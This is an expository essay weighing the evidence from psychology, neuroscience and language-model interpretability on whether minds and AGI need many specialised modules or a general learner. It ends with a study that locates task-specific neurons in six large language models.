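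Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained the difference by proposing that people have an evolved system for detecting cheats. She tested this against two other explanations. One was that people do better with familiar rules, so she used bargains her participants had never heard of. The other was that people learn a general way of thinking about permission. She reports eight tests for which the theories predicted different results, and all eight favoured hers.

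Researchers have also reversed the bargain to "If you fill up my car, you may drive it." In formal logic, only someone who filled up and didn't drive would break this rule. Most people still look for someone who drove without filling up, so stating a rule as a bargain doesn't simply make people more logical.

Van Lier and colleagues tested whether detecting cheats takes general mental effort. They asked 281 students to reason about either a bargain or an ordinary rule, and had some remember a pattern of dots at the same time. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the ordinary rule but not on the bargain. This result would be expected if an automatic, specialised system detects cheats, although the difference between the two effects was only just statistically significant.

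The main objection is that the two versions are different tasks. *A cheater-detection module?* points out that people fail when they have to test whether a statement is true, but succeed with rules about what someone *must* do. They also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is cheating anyone. Some evolutionary psychologists responded by proposing a separate system for hazards. They may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if they add a module for every new result.

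Language models are an unusual comparison because nobody gave them a system for catching cheats. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave several older models new versions of the puzzle. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The people in the study, who had to choose exactly two cards, did much worse than those in Cosmides's experiments, and only the slowest 15% beat chance on the realistic rules.

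Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have copied the pattern from human writing, so the result doesn't rule out an evolved system in people. But it shows that a learner can acquire the pattern without one, which makes the Wason puzzle weak evidence that general intelligence needs separately built parts.

### Specialised regions and selective losses

Brain scans give more direct evidence. Researchers measure blood flow while people do two tasks that are as similar as possible, then look for regions that respond much more to one than to the other.

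| Ability | What researchers compare | Where the difference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Faces and other objects | A patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area |
| Language | Sentences and lists of made-up words | Frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left |
| Understanding other minds | Stories about a mistaken belief and about an out-of-date photograph | An area above and behind the right ear |
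| Intuitive physics | Judging which way a tower of blocks will fall and which colour has more blocks | Frontal and parietal areas |

The photograph is a good comparison because it shows something that is no longer true, as a mistaken belief does, but involves no mind. *Functional Specialization*, a chapter by evolutionary psychologists, argues that people need separate systems for minds and objects because guessing at thoughts and wishes is "useless for predicting the behavior of a rockslide."

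The boundaries are less neat than the table suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, which scientists once thought only produced speech, also helps people recognise and plan actions. Most sizeable regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, take part in several kinds of task. Specialisation also doesn't prove that genes laid a region out in advance, since people who can read have an area specialised for written words, and writing is only about 5,000 years old.

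A scan shows that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers study people with brain damage. Some can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. In 1997, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, known as C.K., who was very poor at recognising objects but normal at recognising upright faces. The first pattern could arise just because faces are harder to recognise, but that wouldn't explain C.K.'s case. Together, the two kinds of patient suggest that recognising faces and recognising objects depend on partly separate systems in the brain.

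The separation of language from other thought matters most to the debate about AI. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The men had trouble with sentences in which either person could have done the action, such as "The boy chased the girl." Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. At least in these adults, arithmetic didn't depend on working grammar.

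Language models also learn arithmetic from text, which counts against the sceptical view that they reproduce only the part of the mind these men had lost. The three men had also learned to calculate before their injuries, presumably with a good deal of help from language.

The evidence is thinner for the systems that massive modularity adds to Fodor's list. One patient with damage deep in the brain did badly on versions of the Wason puzzle about detecting cheats but fairly well on versions about safety rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that such problems come with other social difficulties rather than alone, and finds little evidence from patients for modules in higher reasoning.

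### The multiple-demand network

Some parts of the brain don't seem to specialise in any one subject. The "multiple-demand network", named by the neuroscientist John Duncan, is a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active when almost any task gets harder, whether it involves arithmetic, remembering locations or ignoring a distraction. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with brain damage. The more damage a person had in this network, the worse they did on tests of fluid intelligence, which use unfamiliar puzzles, relative to what their background would predict. Damage to the language areas didn't predict this loss.

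The network meets some of Fodor's criteria, since it has its own location and damage to it has a characteristic effect. But it takes more than one kind of input, and it could hardly work without access to other knowledge.

People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests depend on something general. Supporters of modules can reply that modules share parts, so a person with a good shared part does better at everything that uses it. Both explanations imply that some of the brain's machinery serves many purposes.

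This weakens the sceptic's argument from the brain to AGI. If a person tackling a new problem in law or chemistry relies heavily on one general network, engineers may not need to reproduce dozens of reasoning systems. Still, the network could contain many procedures. The smallest spot an ordinary brain scan can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same spot through different neurons.

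### What counts as a module

Fodor himself became one of the main critics of massive modularity. In 2000 he argued that a mind made entirely of specialised systems would need a mechanism to send each piece of information to the right system. That mechanism would have to handle every kind of information, so it would be general. Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that the mind could work like a cell, where an enzyme mixes with thousands of molecules and acts only on those that fit it, without anything directing them to it. In the same way, perception could put its results in a shared space, where each specialised system responds only to the kind it can process.

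This answers Fodor's objection, but such a system is no longer encapsulated, or sealed off from the rest of the mind. Barrett and Kurzban accepted this in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) and no longer required modules to be encapsulated. They define a module by functional specialisation, meaning that it evolved to do a particular job and accepts only inputs of a suitable form. The liver, skin and eyes are all specialised too, although no single list of features describes all three. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers "specialisation", in comments that appear in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020).

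*Back to the Fodor-modules* calls definitions this broad uninformative and defends Fodor's stricter one. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue that Fodor and evolutionary psychologists were describing the mind at different levels. They say Fodor described the mind as a person experiences it, with a self that thinks and some processes outside its control, while evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms, and at that level there is no self for a module to be sealed off from. They compare the confusion to mistaking the taste of vanilla for the vanilla molecule, and want psychologists to stop using the word "modularity" without saying which level they mean.

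Egeland disagrees in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that most defenders of massive modularity also claim that each module is limited to a particular subject, and that critics can reasonably dispute this claim.

The sceptical argument about AGI depends on how its second premise defines a module. On Fodor's definition, modules account for much of perception and language but not general reasoning. On Barrett and Kurzban's, nearly everything in the brain is modular, but we can infer little from this about how many separate inventions AGI requires, because a single learning process could produce many specialised parts.

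### Gigerenzer's toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer divides the mind by method instead of by subject. He argues that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each working well in certain circumstances. In 1996, he and Daniel Goldstein described one called take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two towns has more people.

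A person using it first ranks the available cues by validity:

validity = correct predictions / all pairs in which the cue differs

If a cue favours one town over the other in 100 pairs, and the favoured town is larger in 87 of them, the cue's validity is 87%. The person then checks the cues in order and stops at the first one that separates the two towns. The following example uses invented towns and figures.

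| Cue | Validity | Alden | Brook |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 87% | Yes | No |
| Regional capital | 77% | No | Yes |
| University | 71% | No | Yes |

The first cue doesn't help, because neither town is the national capital. The second favours Alden, so the person chooses Alden and ignores the rest. If the person had counted each cue as a vote, Brook would have won by two to one.

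Ignoring some of the evidence can make predictions slightly more accurate. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared methods on 20 sets of real data. Take-the-best was correct on 71% of new cases, against 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every cue. Regression had fitted the original data better, by 77% to 75%, but when it has few examples to learn from, some of the weights it gives to minor cues reflect chance. The results show that a crude rule can generalise well, but they don't show that people normally use it. In experiments, people use take-the-best more often when looking up each cue takes time or money.

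### From evolved brains to machines

Even if the brain were entirely a collection of specialised systems, AGI might not have to be built that way. Evolution can only modify what already exists. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Both eyes work, so an eye doesn't have to be built like ours.

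The brain also evolved under tight limits on energy and genetic information. It runs on about 20 watts. The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits for the whole body. That is about a fifth of what a language model with 8 billion parameters could store at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. They can encode rules for growth and learning, and perhaps compact designs for some specialised circuits. Engineers can use far more power and data, but they can't run an experiment for millions of years.

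Cosmides and Tooby's reasons for specialisation also apply less to a language model than to an ancestral human. They argue that a general learner has no single measure of success, but a language model has one in its prediction loss. That loss doesn't measure survival, but AGI doesn't have to reproduce. They also argue that nobody can learn certain lessons in one lifetime, but a language model trains on the records of many lifetimes, including accounts of snake bites and studies of inbreeding. Finally, they argue that a system without prior knowledge would have to consider every possibility. A trained network has learned which possibilities are likely. It started without that knowledge, but training didn't have to try every possible network, because each step used the slope of the loss to choose the next change.

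Tooby claims that any general intelligence will need many programs, whoever or whatever writes them. He doesn't believe machines must copy the brain. He writes that evolution has explored only a tiny subset of all possible programs, and that countless others remain to be built.

Part of the sceptical case still holds. The brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, so no finished system shows that a more uniform design would be enough. The brain's specialised regions also show which abilities a machine might need. People have machinery for judging whether a stack of boxes will fall, which suggests that a system that can't do this lacks a useful ability, and perhaps one that is hard to learn from text. But engineers can't learn from brain science whether to design that machinery or let training produce it.

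### Two uses of "bag of heuristics"

Mims used the phrase "bag of heuristics" to argue that language models barely think. Tooby, who also doubted that AI was close to human intelligence, wrote that evolution had packed the human mind with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Gigerenzer considers heuristics a strength. A critic who counts heuristics against language models therefore has to name some other difference between the models and the human mind.

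The models that Lehmann and colleagues tested show what such a difference could be. They often picked the more famous river as the longer one. People use almost the same rule, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the recognition heuristic. If a person has heard of only one of two rivers, guessing that one is sensible. The models had less reason to use the rule, because they could often state both lengths, but they lacked a reliable way to set it aside when they had better information.

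People don't reliably judge when a rule applies either. Lampinen and colleagues note that critics cite "simple heuristics" as grounds for doubting that models reason, but people often depend on them too. The critic therefore needs to show that people are better at this judgement. A fair test would give people and models the same cue in two settings, one where it helps and one where it misleads, and compare how quickly each stops using it.

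People may also differ from models in having something besides heuristics. When no familiar rule fits, a person can often work out a new method, and the brain's multiple-demand network seems to be important for this. A critic who takes this view has to name something that a machine without such a system could never do. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle is no longer an example, because models can now work out the rules of new games.

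The critic could also point to how people and language models pick up new heuristics. On German number plates, a single letter before the dash usually stands for a big city. A visitor who learns this can use it the same day to judge which of two towns is bigger, and may still know it years later. A language model can also use the cue as soon as someone mentions it, but its parameters stay the same, so what it was told doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless other software has saved a note.

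## The case that much of the brain is a general learner that predicts

Evolution might have shaped each specialised region of the adult brain for its job, or a single learning process might have run throughout the cortex and made regions specialise because each received different signals. If that process produced most of the specialisation, engineers trying to build AGI would need to find it, or one as good, rather than design dozens of finished parts.

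### One circuit, repeated

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit. In the 1950s he had found that when he pushed an electrode straight down into a cat's cortex, the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of touch, and he called such a vertical group a column. *The life of the cortical column* describes how he turned this finding into a general theory, encouraged by anatomists who had counted about 110 neurons in thin cylinders of tissue almost wherever they looked. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". In his theory every column carries out the same operation, and an area's job depends on its connections.

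Columns are a poor candidate for a universal building block. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems that decades of better methods haven't solved. Columns have no clear edges, many areas aren't arranged in columns at all, and species and individuals differ. Rats have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but these neurons aren't arranged in columns as they are in cats. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no columns for the left and right eye. Some neuroscientists now look instead for a "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between types of neuron, with no fixed boundary. Nobody knows yet whether all mammals share one.

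Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defends a weaker claim in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026). He thinks that someone who fully understood how one area of the cortex works would be well on the way to understanding the others, because all areas run the same learning algorithm with different settings. He points out that cortex with three layers changes gradually into cortex with six. A learning network can gain layers one at a time and still learn at each stage, whereas no series of small, useful changes turns a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles.

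This makes a shared algorithm plausible, but similar circuits could still contain different innate knowledge, just as two identical computers can run different programs. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the input a brain area receives and see whether its function changes.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how they destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

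In 2000, Sur's group reported that neurons in this rewired cortex responded to lines at particular angles and formed a map of those angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. In another experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. They then showed the animals a light that only the rewired side could process. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they weren't treating the signal as a sound.

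The rewired map was less orderly than a normal one, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute that brain areas change function at all. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they note that Sur's group originally suggested a more modest explanation, that the cortex processes different senses in similar ways.

For the question of AGI, that explanation supports the case for a general learner nearly as well as a change of function would. If auditory cortex can process images without any redesign, its method isn't specific to sound. But vision and hearing are both senses, and the experiment doesn't show that the same tissue could have learned grammar.

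### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

People born blind provide a harder test. Their visual areas become active when they listen to sentences, and more so when the grammar is complex, according to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The same areas respond to spoken arithmetic, and more strongly to harder sums. People with a stronger response to sentences also tend to do better on grammar tasks. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* (Van Ackeren, Barbero and colleagues, 2018) reports that activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, followed speech more closely when the speech was intelligible.

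Some researchers conclude that young cortex can learn to perform almost any function. When the eyes send no signals, input from the language and control networks dominates the visual areas and shapes what they learn. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* proposes that this happens through Hebbian learning, a simple rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

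Others think an area keeps its function but takes input from another sense. In blind people, the area that normally handles visual motion responds to moving sounds, and the face area responds when they touch a face. Makin and Krakauer describe a similar result in deaf cats. When researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, deaf cats had trouble locating things by sight, while hearing cats didn't. When they cooled a visual area, both groups lost the ability. The auditory area had helped with a related task but hadn't replaced the visual cortex.

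Makin and Krakauer argue that the visual cortex may respond weakly to language in everyone, and that blindness may amplify this response. In support, *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* (Seydell-Greenwald, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports such responses in sighted people. However, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that spoken words didn't raise activity there above its resting level in sighted people.

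It is also unclear whether blind people need this activity to understand language. When researchers disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, blind people made more mistakes, mostly of meaning, in naming a verb to go with a noun. But the effects of the pulses can spread to other parts of the brain.

Makin and Krakauer's most striking evidence comes from children born with cataracts. Some had surgery as late as age 12, yet they could see a little immediately and fell for a standard visual illusion. This shouldn't have happened if language had completely taken over their visual cortex. It is also hard to explain if all vision is learned, although some light may have reached their eyes through the cataracts before surgery.

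Xiao and colleagues accept that nobody has proved that visual cortex learns an entirely new kind of computation, but argue that amplifying existing signals doesn't explain why its response grows with the difficulty of a sentence or a sum. The results suggest that the cortex can learn a wide range of tasks, but only those its long-range connections allow.

### A reading area that nobody evolved

The brain's reading area can't have evolved for reading, because writing is too recent and most people's ancestors were illiterate until a few generations ago. In a 2010 study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned as adults. The better a person could read, the more strongly the area responded to written words.

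The reading area meets several of Fodor's criteria for a module. It has a typical location, it works quickly and automatically, and damage to it can leave a person able to speak and even write but barely able to read. So at least one module in the adult brain came from learning.

The location of the reading area isn't arbitrary, though. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scanning children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8. The brain connections at 5 predicted where the reading area would appear. Dehaene proposes that reading recycles tissue already suited to recognising small shapes and well connected to the language areas. The area may not be purely visual, since sighted people who learn Braille also use it to read by touch. *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* suggests that the area's activity in blind readers may partly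 reflect language in general.

### How much the genome can specify

Genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one, and some arithmetic shows how far short they fall. The human genome's 3.1 billion letters, or base pairs, hold about 775 MB at 2 bits each. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of which neuron each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses (connections) leads to would need

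10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 TB.

This is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Storing even one bit per synapse, to record whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 TB.

Byrnes applies the argument to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. He infers that the connections into these cells are random on a small scale. In fruit flies, cells that do a similar job are connected differently even in genetically identical flies. If the connections are random, the neurons that receive the granule cells' signals can do nothing useful until they learn which signals to rely on.

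The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the best-known reply in 2019. He agrees that the genome can't list the wiring, a limit he calls the "genomic bottleneck", but points out it can contain compact rules. A short instruction such as "connect to every neuron of type B within a tenth of a millimetre" can determine billions of synapses. Spiders can hunt soon after hatching and foals can stand within hours of birth, so such rules can evidently build circuits that work with very little learning. In 2024 Zador and his colleagues showed that a small artificial network could generate the starting connections of a much larger one, which then did well on some tasks before any training of its own.

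The genome is therefore too small to hold a detailed list of the brain's wiring, but its size doesn't rule out many specialised circuits. Its 775 MB could hold the text of roughly a thousand novels, at less than a megabyte each. Much of the genome probably does nothing for the brain, but the rest could still encode strong biases about what to notice and how to learn.

### Learning and steering

Byrnes combines learning with innate design by dividing the brain in two. He thinks that more than 90% of its volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. He means that these areas start out producing signals no more useful than chance, like an artificial network before training. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so these areas aren't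 blank slates.

The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. In *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem. It controls reactions such as goosebumps and vomiting, and sends rewards and error signals to the learning parts. For example, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's rewards gaining status, so similar learning algorithms produce very different skills.

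Byrnes uses this division to explain why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape could be a bird of prey. Genes can't connect the escape circuit to the neurons for birds in the visual cortex, because what the mouse has seen determines which neurons those are. So the brainstem has its own crude detector, wired directly to the escape circuit.

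The same arrangement can produce modules without a design for each one. Newborns' brainstems seem to direct their attention towards faces. The visual cortex then receives many images of faces, and part of it comes to specialise in them. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys who never saw a face, because the people raising them wore welding masks, didn't develop the usual face areas. But blind people have a face area that responds to touch, which suggests that the brain's connections predispose a particular area to process faces even without sight.

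Byrnes accepts that adult cortex has many distinct areas, citing a count of 180, but denies that these areas have useful innate content. He says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would be compatible with learning from scratch, although he doubts there are so many. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* proposes the related idea that evolution built many specific goals for training different parts of the cortex.

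This answers part of Cosmides and Tooby's case, because innate rewards, such as disgust at incest and affection for relatives, can supply the measures of success that they thought a general learner would lack. The learner still has to work out how to earn those rewards, which takes knowledge that genes can't contain, such as who its relatives are.

The evidence for such a sharp division is fairly thin. If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control every useful thing newborns do that they haven't learned. He cites a 2023 review that argues the cortex doesn't control movement at birth. But he acknowledges that newborn studies are hard to interpret, partly because babies can learn in the womb and have been awake for about 4 million seconds by three months old. He is confident mainly because the hypothesis has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. This is weaker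 evidence than passing a test that could have refuted the hypothesis, since he can often explain an awkward fact by proposing another innate reward.

### Predictive coding

A general learner needs something to learn from, and prediction provides a constant supply, because the next moment always shows whether the last guess was right. Predictive coding is a specific theory of how the cortex might do this. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, it works in a loop:

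1. A higher area sends a prediction of what the area below should be receiving.
2. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its actual input.
3. Only the difference, the error, passes up.
4. The higher area corrects its estimate and sends a new prediction.

The correction follows a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + k × error

Suppose the higher area predicts a brightness of 10 and the actual brightness is 14, an error of 4. With k = 0.5, the estimate moves to 12, then 13, then 13.5. In fog, where the signal is less reliable, k should be smaller. Over many rounds, the connections slowly change, so the first prediction in a familiar situation is closer to the truth.

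Rao and Ballard trained a small model of this kind on patches of photographs. Some of its units came to respond to short lines but not to long ones, as some neurons in visual cortex do. The model's higher level could predict the middle of a long line from the parts around it, so little error remained. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues found a similar effect in mice running through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past them as they ran. When the walls suddenly stopped but the mouse kept running, some neurons in its visual cortex fired strongly.

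But a surprising event is usually also a change, and neurons respond less to anything that repeats, whether or not the animal expects it. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues separated surprise from change by playing people groups of five tones. In most groups the last tone differed from the other four, but occasionally all five were the same. Listeners soon learned to expect the odd tone, yet their brains still produced an early response to it. A later response appeared only when a group broke the overall pattern by ending without the odd tone. Supporters of the prediction theory can reply that the early areas predict only from the last second or so. That may be true, but a theory that allows each area its own expectations is hard to refute.

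How the cortex learns is also unsettled. Developers train artificial networks by backpropagation, which uses the final error to calculate how to adjust every connection. Byrnes notes that real neurons can't carry out the standard version and the many proposed substitutes remain unproven. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) says any full account must approximate a general-purpose algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence" and show how known circuits carry it out. The first requirement assumes that such an algorithm exists, which sceptics about AGI would dispute.

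The brain could also predict a great deal without using this circuit. When people read "He spread the warm bread with socks", their brains react to the last word within about 400 milliseconds, and the reaction is smaller for words that fit the sentence. This shows that context affects how the brain processes a word, but not whether separate neurons carry predictions and errors.

### Language models and brain activity

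Language models gave neuroscientists a new way to test whether the brain predicts words. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening. They gave each model the same text, fitted a formula that predicted a person's brain activity from the model's internal activity, and tested the formula on passages they had left out. For some of the data, the best models predicted nearly all the activity that anyone could predict, given how noisy the recordings were. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

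Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. In 2022 they reported that brain activity before a word began already contained information about that word. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a model to choose new sentences that it predicted would strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects.

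The fitted formula is a weak point because it can pick up anything that varies in both the model and the brain. If brain activity rises towards the end of a sentence, for example, a model whose internal activity records each word's position will match the brain, whatever else it computes. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed Schrimpf's data in 2024 and found problems of this kind. In one dataset, sentence length and position accounted for the whole match between the brain and an untrained model. Together with the meanings of individual words, they accounted for most of the match with a trained model.

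Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offer another explanation for the link with prediction. A network that predicts text well has to learn features that are useful for many language tasks, and the brain may use those features without predicting words. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler also found in 2023 that larger models were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, partly because they predicted names too well.

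These studies make it likely that language models and the brain's language areas represent text in partly similar ways. They provide little evidence about general intelligence, because people with severe damage to those areas can still calculate and reason.

### How much skilled thought is recall

In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase argued that chess skill depends largely on stored patterns. They estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of small arrangements of pieces, many of which suggest a move. If so, strong players should still play well with almost no time to think. In 2004 Bruce Burns found that results in blitz chess, where players have less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings. But players who do well at blitz may also calculate faster, and experts still find better moves when they have more time.

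Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory explains how calculation could turn into recall. It holds that each time a person solves a problem, they store a separate memory of it. When the problem comes up again, they start calculating the answer and retrieving all the stored memories at the same time, and whichever finishes first determines the response. The more memories there are, the more likely it is that one will be retrieved quickly. If retrieval times were spread evenly between 0 and 1 second, the fastest of N memories would take 1/(N + 1) seconds on average, so one memory would take half a second and the fastest of nine would take a tenth. Performance therefore improves quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does for many skills.

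Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the letters, so adding 5 takes them longer than adding 2. After enough practice, the difference almost disappears for the sums they have practised, but they go back to counting when given new letters.

The small networks that learned wrap-around arithmetic memorised answers first and found the rule later. Logan's participants, by contrast, could do alphabet arithmetic slowly as soon as somebody explained it, and ended up remembering the answers. So the finished skill can be recall, as Kilov argues, even if recall doesn't explain how a person acquired it.

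Habit takes even less thought. In diary studies that Wendy Wood and colleagues published in 2002, between a third and a half of people's actions were ones they repeated almost every day in the same setting, often while thinking about something else. Researchers who study rats define habit more strictly, as behaviour that continues after the animal stops wanting the result. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make it ill after it eats that food. After brief training, the rat presses less. After long training, it keeps pressing. Researchers have had trouble producing the same effect in people, and five attempts described in a 2018 paper failed. People can usually interrupt a habit when they notice that it no longer serves them.

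People go beyond recall when they follow a new instruction, see that an old method no longer applies, or notice that two unrelated problems have the same structure. They do this less often than they think, but a few such moments can matter more than years of routine, because once one person works out a method, others can remember it instead of working it out themselves.

### What culture supplies

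Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to what they learn from one another. Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Traditional cooks grate, wash and boil it and leave parts of it to stand for days. The poisoning builds up slowly, so someone who skipped a step might feel fine for years, and a person experimenting alone would probably drop the steps that matter. Cooks who copied their elders stayed healthy without knowing why.

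In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but far better at learning from others. This suggests that a small child's advantage lies largely in learning from people, although having human testers may have helped the children.

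Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that culture supplies ways of thinking as well as knowledge, and that people learn to imitate, and to understand other minds, much as they learn to read. In her view, genes provide stronger general learning, better self-control and an early interest in faces and voices. Byrnes points out that babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, as well as at adults who stick out theirs. Many psychologists used to cite newborns' response to adults as proof that imitation is innate.

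Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and its history supports both sides. The first pupils had no shared language to copy, and younger children turned their signs into a language with a much richer grammar. So children can add structure that nobody taught them. But the older signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and in 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that these signers did badly on tests of understanding mistaken beliefs, even as adults. The signers improved after learning more of those signs from younger people.

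If Henrich and Heyes are broadly right, a list of the brain's evolved parts leaves out much of what makes people capable, and a good deal of that is in the text that language models train on. The recipe for cassava is easy to write down, but learning to tell what another person believes probably takes years of conversation.

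## Specialised parts that form in networks during training

Even if AGI needs a combination of different algorithms, engineers may not have to write each one. The brain's reading area becomes specialised through learning, and an artificial network might form specialised parts in the same way. Researchers can check by looking for such parts in networks whose designers didn't build any in.

A specialised part of a network should contribute much more to one ability than to others. Switching it off should damage that ability and spare others, while switching off a different part should do the reverse. The network should also reuse the part across tasks. Neurons that help with sums only when there is an equals sign serve one format of exercise, not arithmetic in general. Ranking a million neurons by how much they contribute to arithmetic is not enough to identify a specialised part, because a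 thousand of them will come top in any network.

Researchers had already found such parts in small networks. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which use their activity at each step as part of the input to the next, on a set of simple tasks from neuroscience. In some of these networks, the units formed groups that served particular tasks. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and each network split into one part for faces and another for objects. In both cases, the researchers chose the tasks, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that isn't divided by kind of problem.

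### Four kinds of task in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, describes a search for specialised parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The researchers used 46 tasks and sorted them into four groups, each corresponding to a network in the human brain:

- 8 language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are"
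- 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code
- 9 physical tasks, such as judging whether a rubber duck floats
- 9 social tasks, such as saying how someone feels after losing a competition

Every problem came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

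score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of the neuron on the answer.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its score is the difference in activity times this effect, or 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes the two words but has no effect on the verb scores zero. This calculation quickly estimates the results of activation patching for every neuron at once.

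The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons kept for both by the number kept for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups. They also had a program sort the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps. The clusters agreed well with the researchers' own groups, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

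Next, they tested whether the neurons mattered. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem.

| Source of the neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same group | Drop on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
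| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all tasks, the average drop was 25.9 points within a group and 2.5 points between groups. The difference for social reasoning was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked one of the models how heat ages a rubber band. When they switched off a larger set of its language neurons, its physics stayed correct but its grammar got worse. When they switched off physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

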